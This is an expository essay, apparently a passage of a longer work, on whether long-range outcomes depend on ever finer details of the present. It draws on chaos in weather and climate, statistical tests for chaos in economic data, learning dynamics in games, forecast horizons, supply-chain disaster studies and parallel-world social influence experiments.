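The formula applies to measurements that leave a range of possible states, not to an exact starting state. It does not give a time after which a measurement stops being useful, and it does not fit the weather perfectly. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, notes that the daily and yearly cycles can be predicted indefinitely, while the predictability of everything else falls to zero. For example, the calendar date helps forecast the temperature in Paris however far ahead the forecast is.

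Premise 2 is therefore much stronger for causal dependence than for informational dependence. A better instrument can make a detail useful for longer, so a forecaster may have a reason to observe more for a ten-day forecast than for a five-day one. But observing today's clouds more closely would not improve a forecast for a particular day next year, even though almost any of them could change that day's weather.

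### Whether a wing-flap changes the odds of a storm

Philosophers disagree about how to describe this situation. Barry Loewer wrote in 2023 that a butterfly's flap off Africa can make a difference to the probability of a storm in the Caribbean. Park replies in *Causation Beyond Manipulation* that the storm can depend on the flap although the storm's probability does not.

Park considers all the slightly different ways in which a butterfly might flap its wings, and all the ways in which it might keep still, while the rest of the atmosphere stays exactly the same. A small fraction of the flaps lead to a tornado in Texas a month later. Because the system is mixing, so does almost exactly the same fraction of the ways of keeping still:

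P(tornado | flap) ≈ P(tornado | no flap) ≈ P(tornado)

Suppose that the butterfly flapped and a tornado occurred. If the butterfly had kept still, the weather would, in effect, have been drawn again at random. If the chance of a tornado at that place and time is one in 100,000, there would almost certainly have been no tornado, so in this sense the tornado depended on the flap. But on a day without a tornado, keeping still would have had a one in 100,000 chance of producing one. Days without tornadoes are so much more common that the two effects cancel out. Lorenz likewise proposed in his 1972 talk that tiny disturbances do not make tornadoes more or less frequent over the years, but at most change the order in which weather events occur.

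A sneeze in London moments before the tornado would not change its probability either, but here the reason is that no way of sneezing could stop it. The sneeze and the flap are statistically indistinguishable, so finding no correlation between a small event and a distant outcome is weak evidence that the event had no effect.

Part of the disagreement is about what to hold fixed when imagining that the butterfly had not flapped. Loewer suggests holding fixed only the large-scale conditions. Park objects that this would make a tornado on a remote planet seem to depend on the flap, because rerunning that planet's weather from its large-scale conditions would probably not produce the tornado again. Park's equation concerns flapping in general, whereas one exact flap in one exact atmosphere makes the tornado either certain or impossible. Park concludes that there is no definite answer to whether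 the flap caused the tornado in the ordinary sense of "cause", which normally implies both that the outcome would otherwise have been different and that someone could have predicted the difference.

Park gives the weather a Lyapunov time of about 14 days, which is doubtful because it would mean that errors double every ten days, far more slowly than in Lorenz's estimates. This does not affect the logic of his argument. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) raise a more serious objection in *Butterfly effects*. They argue that a butterfly is too small to cause a tornado because friction between air molecules dominates at its scale. If they are right, the flap is like the sneeze, and Park's argument would need a larger disturbance, such as a thunderstorm that no weather station detects.

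Once the details of the present state no longer affect a forecast, two forecasters who began with different estimates of that state will give nearly the same long-range odds. Franklin (2025), in *(Some) Weather Probabilities are Ontic and Objective*, argues from this convergence that some medium-term weather probabilities are objective features of the world. He limits the claim to forecasts that describe the weather in suitably broad categories.

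### The few quantities that last

Some facts about the present stay informative much longer than others. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that chaos erases nearly all information about a system except a few summary variables. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* is named after the game in which players whisper a message along a line. By the end, the words are usually wrong, but the length of the message may be about right.

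Call the original message M₀ and the message after n whispers Mₙ. Each player hears only the previous one, so the information that Mₙ contains about M₀ can never increase. It also cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. Once it has done so, each whisper passes on all the information that is left. Wentworth proves that this requires some feature of each message to match a feature of the next with certainty:

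f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁)

Information that no such feature carries eventually disappears. In a sealed box of gas, collisions soon scramble the positions of the molecules, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. Those three quantities are enough to work out the temperature and pressure. Wentworth believes most human concepts are similar summaries of whatever remains informative at a distance.

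Repeated copying can also preserve information that no single copy keeps exactly. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two strings to match the length of a third, then two more to match each of those, and so on, always with a small random error. If σ is the typical error in one cut, the squared error in the average length adds up to

σ² (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = σ²

After any number of rounds, the average of all the strings is therefore about as accurate as a single copy of the original.

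A commenter on the essay called the mathematics "pretty tautological", since a quantity that can only fall but must stay above zero has to level off. The commenter also objected that the theorem does not show how to find the lasting quantities. The theorem concerns what can be learned about one fixed source from distant evidence, so it does not prove that a single summary of nearby things is enough to predict everything far away.

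The theorem is also consistent with there being many lasting quantities. A gas has few, but cells copy DNA, and people copy laws and records, accurately enough to preserve an enormous number of details for centuries. The theorem does not specify how long the other information takes to disappear. Heat in the upper ocean changes, so it would not count as a lasting quantity, but it remains useful to forecasters for months. Wentworth's argument also requires some noise, such as quantum uncertainty, or an observer with limited precision, because the exact state of a perfectly deterministic gas whose motion could run in reverse would never lose any information about the past. The argument therefore supports the claim that informational dependence shrinks, but not the claim that causal dependence does.

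### Two questions about the climate

The loss of information about the starting state makes another kind of prediction possible. Lorenz defined climate as the statistics of the weather over a long period, and he distinguished climatic predictions of the first and second kind. The first kind concerns how those statistics will change over time, such as whether the next century will be colder than this one. The second concerns how they would differ under changed conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. Later writers often use "the first kind" for any forecast from a known starting state, including a weather forecast, as *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* does for Lorenz's three-variable model.

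The three-variable model shows why statistics can be easier to predict than events. Its equations are symmetric between the two directions of rotation, so from almost any starting state, the fluid spends half its time turning each way over a long run. Adding a constant push to the equations can make the fluid spend more time turning one way. A researcher can measure the new proportions from a long simulation without predicting when any reversal will happen.

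Climate scientists can project the effects of carbon dioxide for the same reason. The extra gas changes how much heat the Earth loses to space, which alters the statistics of the weather whatever the initial weather was. Carbon dioxide can change the probability of a storm in a way that a butterfly cannot. Franklin notes that lawsuits over extreme weather rely on this distinction, because they compare the probability of an event under actual emissions with its probability under much lower ones.

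Predicting the actual course of the climate is harder, but Lorenz did not think it hopeless. Predictability depends more on how slowly large errors reach their maximum than on how fast small ones grow, and the slow-changing oceans may delay that maximum. Annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred.

Lorenz also noticed that if the next decade is predictable from the current state of the oceans, it is not a typical decade, so modellers can learn little about the long-run statistics from a ten-year simulation. To measure the effect of carbon dioxide, they have to simulate a period long enough for the influence of the initial conditions to fade.

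### Rounding errors and fifty-year trends

Even several decades can be too short for climate statistics to stabilize. In 2015 Jennifer Kay and colleagues described the Community Earth System Model Large Ensemble, a set of simulations of the climate from 1920 to 2100. All used the same model and the same greenhouse gas levels, and their starting air temperatures differed by only about 10^-14 °C, the size of a computer's rounding error. The planet as a whole warmed by nearly the same amount in each simulation, but regional trends diverged. Over the fifty winters to 2012, parts of North America cooled in some simulations and warmed strongly in others.

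A simple calculation suggests why. If a region's average winter temperature varies independently from year to year with a standard deviation s, the warming or cooling that appears by chance over n years has a standard deviation of about

s √(12/n)

When s is 2°C and n is 50, this comes to about 1°C. If greenhouse gases add 1°C of warming over the same period, roughly one simulation in six will still show a cooling trend. The global average temperature varies much less from year to year, so with an s of 0.1°C, chance contributes only about 0.05°C.

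A region's climate over fifty years can thus depend causally on the fourteenth decimal place of a temperature, which nobody could measure. Scientists can still estimate the range of likely trends and how greenhouse gases shift it. But city planners have to prepare for most of that range, because the statistics are reliable only over many simulations and their city will experience just one outcome.

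### Climates with more than one stable state

A system's long-run statistics may also depend on its initial state. Lorenz called a system *transitive* if it has only one set of long-run statistics, and *intransitive* if it has two or more and never switches between them. In laboratory experiments, fluid in a heated, rotating dish can behave either way. Some of the simplest climate models are intransitive, with one steady state that resembles an ice age and another that resembles the present climate.

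An intransitive system is not mixing as a whole, so some information about its starting state always remains useful. Knowing which of two possible climates the system is in improves a forecast for any later date. Near the boundary between the two, a tiny difference in the starting state could decide which climate prevails permanently, and a forecaster who knew where the boundary lay could predict the effect.

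Lorenz also described *almost intransitive* systems, which keep one set of statistics for a long time and then switch to another without any obvious slow cause. He mentioned a conjecture that the alternation of ice ages and warmer periods works like this, but could not tell whether it was true. If it is, even a simulation of thousands of years can mislead, because the model may stay in the warm state throughout and produce steady statistics with no sign of the other climate.

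## Whether economies amplify small differences

Premise 3 is that economies and societies amplify small differences as the atmosphere does. This is hard to test for economies because economists have no agreed equations comparable to the laws of fluid motion in meteorology. Meteorologists can run a trusted model from two almost identical states and watch the results diverge. The same experiment with an economic model shows how the model behaves, but not necessarily how the economy does, because a rival model that fits the same data may show no divergence.

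Economists also have little data. Most countries publish figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what they produce, four times a year, so a series that began in 1950 now has about 300 entries. Vonich and Hakim had 732 starting states for the weather from 2020 alone. Wars, droughts and pandemics keep disturbing the economy while economists measure it, and its rules change whenever a government rewrites its taxes or a central bank adopts a new policy. Economic forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, can also change what happens. A central bank that expects a recession may cut interest rates and prevent it.

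### The search for chaos in economic records

In the 1980s some economists looked for chaos directly in economic data. William Barnett and Ping Chen reported finding it in measures of the money supply. Two other economists confirmed the result with the same data, but others disputed it and questioned nearly every other published finding of this kind. *A Single-Blind Controlled Competition among Tests for Nonlinearity and Chaos* (Barnett, Gallant and colleagues, 1997) recounts the dispute and concludes that economists agreed on very little, and did not even agree on whether their data contained any nonlinear pattern.

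Much of this work used the Brock–Dechert–Scheinkman (BDS) test, set out in *A test for independence based on the correlation dimension* (1996). The test checks whether each value in a series is independent of the values before it. Suppose that, in a record of monthly growth rates, 40% of all pairs of months match, meaning their rates are within a set distance of each other. If the months are independent, two runs of two months should match in both months 16% of the time (40% of 40%). If 25% of the pairs of runs match instead, one month's rate carries information about the next.

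In general, C_m(ε) is the share of pairs of m-month runs that match in every place, and independence implies

C_m(ε) ≈ C₁(ε)^m

The test statistic is the difference between the two sides, scaled by the variation that chance would produce:

W = √n (C_m(ε) − C₁(ε)^m) / σ_m

Here n is the number of observations. A value above 2 or 3 is evidence against independence. Even a simple linear pattern would make the test reject independence, so researchers usually fit a linear model first and test what it leaves unexplained.

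Tests of this kind have often found leftover dependence in economic and financial series. That is much weaker than finding chaos, because random processes can also produce it. Economists commonly model daily stock returns with a process called GARCH, in which the direction of each day's move is random but large moves tend to follow large moves. Barnett and colleagues used the version

y_t = √h_t × u_t, with h_t = 1 + 0.1 y²_{t−1} + 0.8 h_{t−1}

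where u_t is a random shock and h_t sets the typical size of the move. The BDS test correctly detects that the sizes are related. But if two copies of this process start with slightly different values of h and receive the same shocks, the gap between them shrinks by an average of 10% per step. The process has memory, volatility and no sensitive dependence. MathWorld, a mathematics reference site, gives the same warning in its entry on the test: rejecting independence does not establish that the data are chaotic.

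Simple chaos, meaning chaos in a system with few variables, would also be surprising in asset prices. Such a system is predictable for a short while, so traders could profit from the pattern, and their trades would tend to remove it. Barnett and Serletis (1998), in *Martingales, Nonlinearity, and Chaos*, contrast this kind of chaos with the efficient-markets view, which holds that the best forecast of tomorrow's price is roughly today's price.

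### A blind comparison of five tests

To find out why the results conflicted, Barnett and colleagues organised a competition. They generated artificial data from five known processes, with 380 observations in the short series and 2,000 in the long ones, and emailed the ten series without labels to specialists in the different tests. Four of the processes were random, and only one of those was linear. The fifth was a chaotic rule with no randomness:

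y_t = 3.57 y_{t−1} (1 − y_{t−1})

Each test had to decide a question of its own, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

| Test | Hypothesis under test | Result on 5 short series | Result on 5 long series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinich bispectrum | one type of nonlinearity is absent | 3 right, 2 wrong | 3 right, 1 wrong, 1 ambiguous |
| BDS | the process is linear | 2 right, 3 ambiguous | 5 right |
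| White's neural network | the average is a linear function of past values | 4 right, 1 wrong | 4 right, 1 wrong |
| Kaplan | the process is linear | 5 right | 5 right |
| Lyapunov exponent | the process is chaotic | 5 right | 5 right |

On the long series, the BDS statistic was between 3 and 10 for the GARCH process and between 262 and 35,434 for the chaotic rule. The test correctly rejected linearity in both cases, so a researcher who took every rejection as a sign of chaos would have wrongly called all three random nonlinear processes chaotic.

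Only the last test in the table checks for chaos itself. It fits a neural network that predicts each value from earlier ones, then calculates the largest Lyapunov exponent from the fitted network. Its score was perfect, but the exponents differed only slightly, at 0.013 per step for the long chaotic series and −0.038 for the long linear one, and nobody knew how to calculate a standard error for these estimates. The competition also had no series that combined chaos with random shocks, though any chaos in a real economy would occur alongside many such shocks.

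All of these tests are designed to detect chaos with few variables. Barnett and colleagues point out that a computer generated the "random" numbers in their four other processes using a deterministic rule too complicated for the tests to detect. An economy with millions of interacting people could likewise be sensitive to tiny differences and still appear random in every test. The failure to find convincing chaos in economic data is therefore evidence against chaos with few variables, but hardly any evidence against chaos with many.

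### Exponents that noise can produce

Newer studies estimate Lyapunov exponents more freely. *Attractor Memory for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) calculates them for all the standard datasets for testing long-range forecasts, finds every one positive, and takes this as a sign of chaos. *Echo State Networks for Bitcoin Time Series Prediction* (2025) likewise treats a positive exponent as evidence of strong chaos. *Time Series Forecastability Measures* (2025) recommends the exponent for telling chaos from noise, but adds that estimating it takes a long, dense series.

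These studies reconstruct the system's states from the data. The usual way to estimate an exponent from such states is to find two moments when the series looked almost the same and measure how quickly it diverged afterwards. Pure noise can also produce a positive exponent this way. In a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, two entries may differ by only 0.001. The entries that follow them are unrelated and differ by about a third on average, so the gap appears to have grown more than 300-fold in one step, although nothing amplified it. If noise often produces positive exponents, finding them in every dataset is unsurprising and adds little to the case for chaos in economies.

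The problem does not arise when researchers know the equations. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) studies a model of auctions in which software adjusts the bids. It estimates the exponent from two simulations that start 10^-8 apart, with the same method astronomers use for the planets. The result is sound for the model, but it does not establish whether real auctions behave this way.

### Players who never settle down

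A more general model suggests that chaos could be common wherever people learn from one another's behaviour. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players, Alice and Bob, who repeatedly play a game with 50 possible moves each. The computer draws the payoffs at random at the start and then leaves them alone. Each player keeps a score Q_i for every move i and plays that move with probability

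x_i = e^(βQ_i) / (sum of e^(βQ_k) over all moves k)

A high β makes a player strongly favour the moves with the best scores. After each round of learning, Alice updates her scores by

Q_i(t+1) = (1 − α) Q_i(t) + Σ_j Π_ij y_j(t)

where Π_ij is her payoff when she plays i and Bob plays j, and y_j is the probability that he plays j. The constant α is the rate at which she forgets. Bob does the same.

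Players settle on fixed strategies mostly when they forget quickly and one player's gain is close to the other's loss. When the players have long memories and their payoffs are unrelated, their strategies usually keep changing forever, often chaotically. The chaos can involve many variables at once, so a player who searched the past for a similar situation would almost never find one. In one simulation, the probability of a move fell as low as 10^-72 before rising again.

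Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that in games with many possible moves, the range of conditions under which learning settles down shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. Chaos does not require a complex game, however, since *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found it with two players and two moves each.

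The model is only loosely connected to real behaviour. Galla and Farmer took their learning rule from experimental economics, where it fits people's choices reasonably well. Whether learning is chaotic depends mainly on the ratio α/β, and pooled experiments gave a value of about 0.03, which can be in the chaotic range, depending on the game. But the ratio varied considerably between experiments, and participants chose among only a few moves. The model also lets each player observe the other's exact probabilities, as if they played endless rounds before each adjustment. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* leaves open whether experiments would detect such chaos, though it offers testable predictions.

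Galla and Farmer note that payoffs in the chaotic games fluctuate in bursts, much as prices do in financial markets, and suggest that this kind of chaos is likely in markets. The resemblance is weak evidence, because a GARCH process produces similar bursts without amplifying small differences.

If the model does describe markets, it supports the first sense of "more of the present", that forecasting further ahead requires greater precision. A forecast of the two-player game starts from the same 98 independent numbers however far ahead it reaches. These numbers represent people's inclinations, which nobody can measure even to one decimal place.

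### Booms that lead to busts

Most business cycle models treat recessions as the result of outside shocks. In these models, an economy left alone would return to steady growth. *Putting the Cycle Back into Business Cycle Analysis* (Beaudry, Galizia and Portier, 2020) argues that the economy generates much of the cycle itself.

Beaudry and colleagues' explanation starts with people's willingness to borrow. When others are spending, unemployment is low and debt seems less risky, so people prefer to buy at the same time as everyone else. In the version they estimated in *Reviving the Limit Cycle View of Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (2015), this is enough to produce booms and busts, and changes in technology make them irregular. Later versions add what they call an accumulation–liquidation cycle, in which a boom leads to the next bust.

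Beaudry and colleagues found that hours worked, unemployment and the use of industrial capacity all fluctuate strongly over a period of about 36 to 40 quarters, or nine to ten years. When they fitted a model with self-sustaining cycles to the data (2016), it needed only very short-lived shocks, whereas most other models need long-lasting ones. Their theory is therefore more closely tied to data on real economies than the random games are. However, a series that began in 1950 contains only about eight cycles of this length, and according to the abstract of the 2020 paper, the conclusion depends partly on counting slightly longer fluctuations as part of the business cycle.

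A self-sustaining cycle is also different from chaos. It requires the steady state to be unstable, so that a small disturbance pushes the economy further from it. Beaudry, Galizia and Portier point out that the economy cannot then diverge without limit, since unemployment never approaches 0 or 100%. It must keep fluctuating, and one possibility is a limit cycle, a loop that the economy approaches from either side. On this loop the largest Lyapunov exponent is zero, so two economies that start a month apart in the cycle remain about a month apart unless different shocks separate them.

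If Beaudry and colleagues are right, long-range forecasts should be somewhat easier than most economists think, because the stage of the current cycle would help predict when the next recession is likely. Their work supports the claim that economies are unstable, but it doesn't show that an economy's distant future depends on tiny details.

### Two quarters for GDP, perhaps less for prices

In practice, economic forecasts lose their value quickly. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, measured how far ahead professional forecasts are better than predicting the long-run average, the equivalent of climatology in meteorology. They used averages of the forecasts that Consensus Economics collects for the G7 countries and the euro area, up to six quarters ahead, mostly from 1996 to 2016.

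A forecast for h quarters ahead is useful only if its errors are smaller than the ordinary variation in the outcome, or in other words if

R²(h) = 1 − (mean squared forecast error) / (variance of the outcome)

is greater than zero. One of their tests compares these two quantities directly. The other asks whether the forecasts and outcomes are positively correlated, and it is more reliable with so few data.

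The typical forecast of quarterly GDP growth stopped being useful after 1.5 quarters on the first test and two on the second. Forecasts for Canada and Japan were useful for one quarter on both tests, and those for the United Kingdom for three. Italy's figure was one quarter on the first test and five on the second, which shows how uncertain the figures for single countries are.

Consumer price forecasts appeared to stay useful for longer, three quarters on both tests. But these forecasts were for inflation over a whole year, as Breitung and Knüppel explain in *The trouble with predictions*. The yearly rate is roughly the sum of four quarterly rates, and someone forecasting the yearly rate for the current quarter already knows three of those four. Even a forecaster who guessed the average for every unknown quarter would therefore predict the yearly rate better than its long-run average does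 for a while. A limit of three quarters for the yearly rate suggests that forecasters can predict the quarterly rate only for the current quarter.

The same choice of definition explains some of the disagreement among earlier studies. Breitung and Knüppel cite one study that found GDP forecasts useful for only about one quarter ahead when it measured growth from quarter to quarter, but about four quarters ahead when it measured growth from year to year. They also warn that their own sample may be too small to detect slight forecasting skill at longer ranges, and that their tests assume average growth stays the same throughout the sample.

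These are practical limits, not intrinsic ones like those that the twin experiments estimate for the weather.

### A short horizon without any amplification

It is tempting to read a horizon of two quarters as evidence of chaos, but outside shocks alone can produce it. Suppose that growth above or below its average, y, follows the rule

y_t = 0.5 y_{t−1} + u_t

where u_t is a new random shock every quarter. The best forecast for h quarters ahead is 0.5^h times today's value, and R²(h) is 0.25^h. The forecast explains 25% of the variation one quarter ahead, 6% two quarters ahead and less than 2% three quarters ahead. With 80 quarters of data, a statistician could easily fail to detect any skill beyond the first or second.

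Yet this economy shrinks small differences. If two copies start with growth rates one percentage point apart and receive the same shocks, the gap is 0.5 points after one quarter and 0.25 points after two. The Lyapunov exponent is ln 0.5, or about −0.7 per quarter. Breitung and Knüppel give a simpler example, in which growth depends only on the previous quarter's value of some unpredictable quantity, so the horizon is exactly one quarter.

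If an economy is chaotic, measuring its present state more accurately would always let economists forecast further ahead. If shocks drive it instead, knowing today's growth exactly would barely improve forecasts, because the errors come from events that have not happened yet. Existing forecast records are not enough to tell which explanation is correct, because nobody has measured an economy ten times more accurately and repeated the forecasts.

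What counts as "outside" also depends on where the economist draws the boundary. Barnett and colleagues note that chaotic weather could leave signs of chaos in economic data even if the economy itself were perfectly linear, and that none of their five tests could identify the source of the chaos. Economists treat an earthquake as a random shock, but it results from stresses that have been building up in the ground for a long time. If the state includes everything that will later disturb the economy, next year's GDP depends causally on a great deal outside the economy. Nobody can yet measure those stresses well enough to forecast the date of an earthquake, so in this case the informational dependence hardly grows.

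### How a disaster reaches firms elsewhere

The best evidence that economic outcomes depend on a wider area comes from natural disasters, which hit some firms and spare others for reasons unrelated to their business. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) studied major disasters in the United States over 30 years. American listed companies must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, so the researchers could work out who supplied whom. They then compared the sales growth of firms that had a supplier in a county hit by a disaster with that of firms that did not.

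After a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. The customers did not make up the lost sales later, and their stock market value fell by about 1%. For each dollar of sales that suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40. Other suppliers of the same customers also lost business, although the disaster had not hit them.

The shock spread to customers only when the stricken supplier made something hard to replace. Barrot and Sauvagnat judged this by the supplier's research spending, its patents and whether its products were standard traded goods. They also found no effect when the two firms were not doing business with each other at the time, so a general fall in demand after the disaster is an unlikely explanation.

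Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, traced the effects of one disaster much further along the supply chain. The earthquake of 11 March 2011 and the tsunami and nuclear accident that followed devastated part of Japan's north-east coast, but the four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of the country's output. The researchers used a credit-reporting agency's records of the suppliers and customers of about 750,000 Japanese firms, about 21,000 of them in the disaster area.

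Carvalho and colleagues sorted firms outside the four prefectures by how many links separated them from the disaster area. A direct customer of a firm in that area was one link away, and that customer's customers were two links away. For comparison, they used firms at least five links away, matched by industry and prefecture.

| Position | Fall in sales growth at one link | At two links | At four links |
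|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.8 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Suppliers | 3.1 points | 2.1 points | 1.0 point |

The groups had not differed significantly in the year before the earthquake. Power cuts could also have explained the effect, but the pattern was similar among firms in western Japan, which uses a different electrical frequency from the east and had no shortage. The effect practically disappeared when Carvalho and colleagues scrambled the network at random and repeated the analysis. Among single-plant firms, which could not have had another factory in the disaster area, the effect was smaller, at 2.3 points for both direct customers and direct suppliers.

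From the first link to the fourth, the effect on a firm therefore shrank by about 18% per link among customers and 31% among suppliers. But the average firm had 5.6 customers and 5.0 suppliers, so the number of firms affected could grow faster than the effect on each one shrank, and the total loss may have increased over the first few links. This cannot go on for long because the network is finite, like the region that affects the weather in Paris, and the chain soon runs out of new firms. Carvalho and colleagues stopped at four links because going further would have left very few firms for comparison.

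A model of how easily firms can substitute one input for another implied that the disaster reduced Japan's GDP growth by a total of 0.47 percentage points in the following year. Without trade between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the reduction would have been 0.21 points, so trade links more than doubled the damage.

The effect on production was short-lived. Japan's industrial output in April 2011 was 13.4% lower than a year earlier, but by February 2012 its year-on-year growth had returned to the rate before the earthquake. In the four prefectures, where output had fallen by more than 40%, it was still about 3.5% below its earlier level.

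### Large shocks and small differences

A multiplier makes the effect of a shock proportional to its size, so it is not sensitive dependence. The $2.40 lost for each dollar and the doubling of the damage in Japan both look like multipliers. The original shocks were also enormous, and neither study shows that a broken machine in one factory would eventually have comparable consequences.

Small shocks do not always cancel out, however. If the sales of a million equal, independent firms each varied by 10%, their total would vary by only 0.01%, because the percentage variation in the total shrinks with the square root of the number of firms. Real economies are much less even. In the Japanese data, the 100 firms with the most customers had more than 5,000 each. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi (2019) review when trouble at one firm or industry can affect a whole economy through links between suppliers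 and customers.

Location can therefore matter more than size. Carvalho and colleagues used their model to forecast the effect of an earthquake that seismologists expect in the Tokai region, a centre of Japanese manufacturing. Over 30 years, they put the chance that such a disaster will cut a year's growth by 0.48 percentage points at more than 50%, and the chance of a cut of up to 2.17 points at more than 10%. These forecasts depend on seismic hazard maps and on who trades with whom, but not on knowing when the earthquake will happen. For the smaller features in premise 2, this means that some individual firms are worth knowing about because they are hubs or hard to replace, but not that a forecaster needs to know about ever smaller firms as the horizon lengthens.

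Of the three senses in which a distant outcome might depend on "more" of the present, a wider area has the most direct support. A firm's sales over the next year can depend on companies four links away that it has never heard of. But the sales data are annual, so we can't tell from them whether the shock took weeks or months to travel each link, and no study here measures how much more of the network matters as the forecast extends further ahead. Most of the average effect had faded by the time a longer horizon would matter. The evidence that longer forecasts need greater precision comes almost entirely from models of learning, and records of real economies neither confirm nor rule out that need.

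Even when the average effect of a shock fades, its effects on individual firms and workers can last. The studies compare thousands of firms, so effects that help some and harm others cancel out in the average, just as a butterfly's flap may change which storms occur without changing how many. The earthquake may have permanently altered which supplier won a contract or which worker moved to Osaka, while total output returned to its earlier path. Someone interested in GDP could ignore those changes after a year or two, but they would still matter to someone interested in the fate of one firm, who would have had little chance of predicting them.

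## Whether social and political outcomes depend on small events

Economists have only one record of each economy, so they cannot check whether a slightly different start would have led to a different outcome. Sociologists can partly get around this problem on a small scale by letting several groups of people face the same choices separately, then comparing the results. Nobody can do this with national politics, where the best substitute is an event decided by luck, such as an assassin's bullet hitting or missing.

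### Eight charts for the same songs

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website, as part of a project that became known as Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned visitors to separate "worlds". In one world, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. In eight others, they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random positions on a grid. In the second, the site listed them in order of popularity in the eight worlds, which made other visitors' choices harder to ignore.

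Nobody saw the counts in the independent world, so its results were used to measure each song's appeal. In the other worlds, the hits were bigger and the flops were worse, but which songs became hits varied from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Listing the songs by popularity increased both the gap between hits and flops and the variation between worlds.

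Different charts would not by themselves prove that anything had amplified small differences, because each world had different visitors, and any two random groups differ a little in taste. Salganik and colleagues therefore split the visitors to the independent world at random into two halves, 1,000 times over, to see how much the charts would differ through taste alone. Their measure for each song i was

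uᵢ = average of |m_ij − m_ik| over all pairs of worlds j and k

where m_ij is the song's share of all downloads in world j. This gap was significantly larger between worlds with visible counts than between the random halves. The feedback from the counts must have enlarged the accidental differences between groups. These accidents kept coming, since each new visitor brought another, so the experiment does not isolate the growth of a single difference at the start.

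### How strong the influence has to be

An early accident may not last. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) works out when it can. Suppose that a share s of earlier visitors chose the worse of two options, and that the next visitor chooses it with probability P(s). The worse option can keep its lead only if the process reaches a point where

P(s) ≥ s

Otherwise each new group favours the worse option less than the earlier groups did. In van de Rijt's example, only 15% of people would choose the worse option if left alone, but 95% of the early visitors happened to choose it. If the next group settles halfway between its own taste and the crowd's, 55% of its members will choose the worse option. If the two groups are equally large, the overall share falls to 75%. In the group after that, 45% choose it, and the overall share keeps falling towards 15%.

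The same reasoning gives a social counterpart to the Lyapunov exponent. In this example, if two worlds differ by one percentage point in s, P(s) for their new visitors differs by only half a point, so the gap closes. The gap widens only where P(s) rises by more than one point for each point of s.

Van de Rijt reanalysed the Music Lab data and found that most of the chance effects on songs' popularity were fading. In the first experiment, the average correlation between a song's rank in the eight worlds and its rank in the independent world rose from 0.63 in the first half of the downloads to 0.78 in the second. The benchmark, the correlation expected if visitors had ignored the crowd altogether, was 0.79. In the second experiment, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.66, against a benchmark of 0.75, although it fell in one of the eight worlds.

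*Leading the Herd astray* reports a harsher test, in which 12,207 people used a similar site. Partway through, Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' download counts, so that the most popular song appeared last with the count of the least popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But van de Rijt found that in all 20 pairs where the swap had favoured the worse song, the better one was regaining ground when the experiment ended. Later visitors were again downloading the best song more than the worst, by 99 to 58 in one world and 75 to 74 in the other. Van de Rijt also ran a longer experiment with seven choices between two options, and the option that people preferred when choosing alone eventually led in every trial.

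Van de Rijt limits the argument to cases in which popularity changes only people's opinions. An early lead can last for other reasons, such as when a shop stops stocking an unpopular product or a telephone network becomes more useful as more people join it. Opinions alone may also be enough, since *The marginal majority effect* (2024) finds that a choice between two options can lock in when a slight majority sways people more than the difference in quality does.

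### Parties that swap sides

*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments that used parallel worlds to study politics, with 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans. In the first, 2,271 people in ten worlds gave their opinions on 20 issues that had no firm party line, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of the worlds, participants could see which party's supporters had so far been more likely to agree with each statement.

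In the two worlds without this information, the parties did not differ significantly on any issue. In the other eight they often did, but the direction varied between worlds. Democrats supported a statement about students' character in one world while Republicans opposed it, and in four others the positions were reversed. For 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were the more favourable party in some worlds and Republicans in others. When Macy and colleagues compared the eight worlds in pairs, the more favourable party differed 49% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

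The first ten people to answer had a large influence. The gap between the parties among those ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed. The gap in the worlds without influence was less predictive. The paper gives its correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another, perhaps because 0.18 is roughly the square of 0.43. In the second experiment, participants predicted which party would agree, with a $100 prize on offer, before giving their own opinions. This seems to have drawn their attention to the issues themselves. The correlation for the first ten fell to 0.42, while the correlation for the worlds without influence rose to 0.69.

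Neither experiment showed any sign of self-correction, but the design made it unlikely. Participants saw which party was ahead but not by how much, so a lead of one percentage point looked the same as a lead of forty. When the parties are almost level, a single answer can change what later participants see. Macy and colleagues chose this design because people usually know which party backs a policy without knowing the exact figures. That seems fair for new issues, and they do not apply the result to issues on which people already have strong religious or ideological commitments.

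Unlike the weather, an opinion that locks in is sensitive to small events mainly during a short period at the beginning. Once one party has a clear lead, a stray answer rarely reverses it. The first ten answers also remain useful for predicting the two-hundredth, whereas a record of today's clouds soon becomes useless for forecasting.

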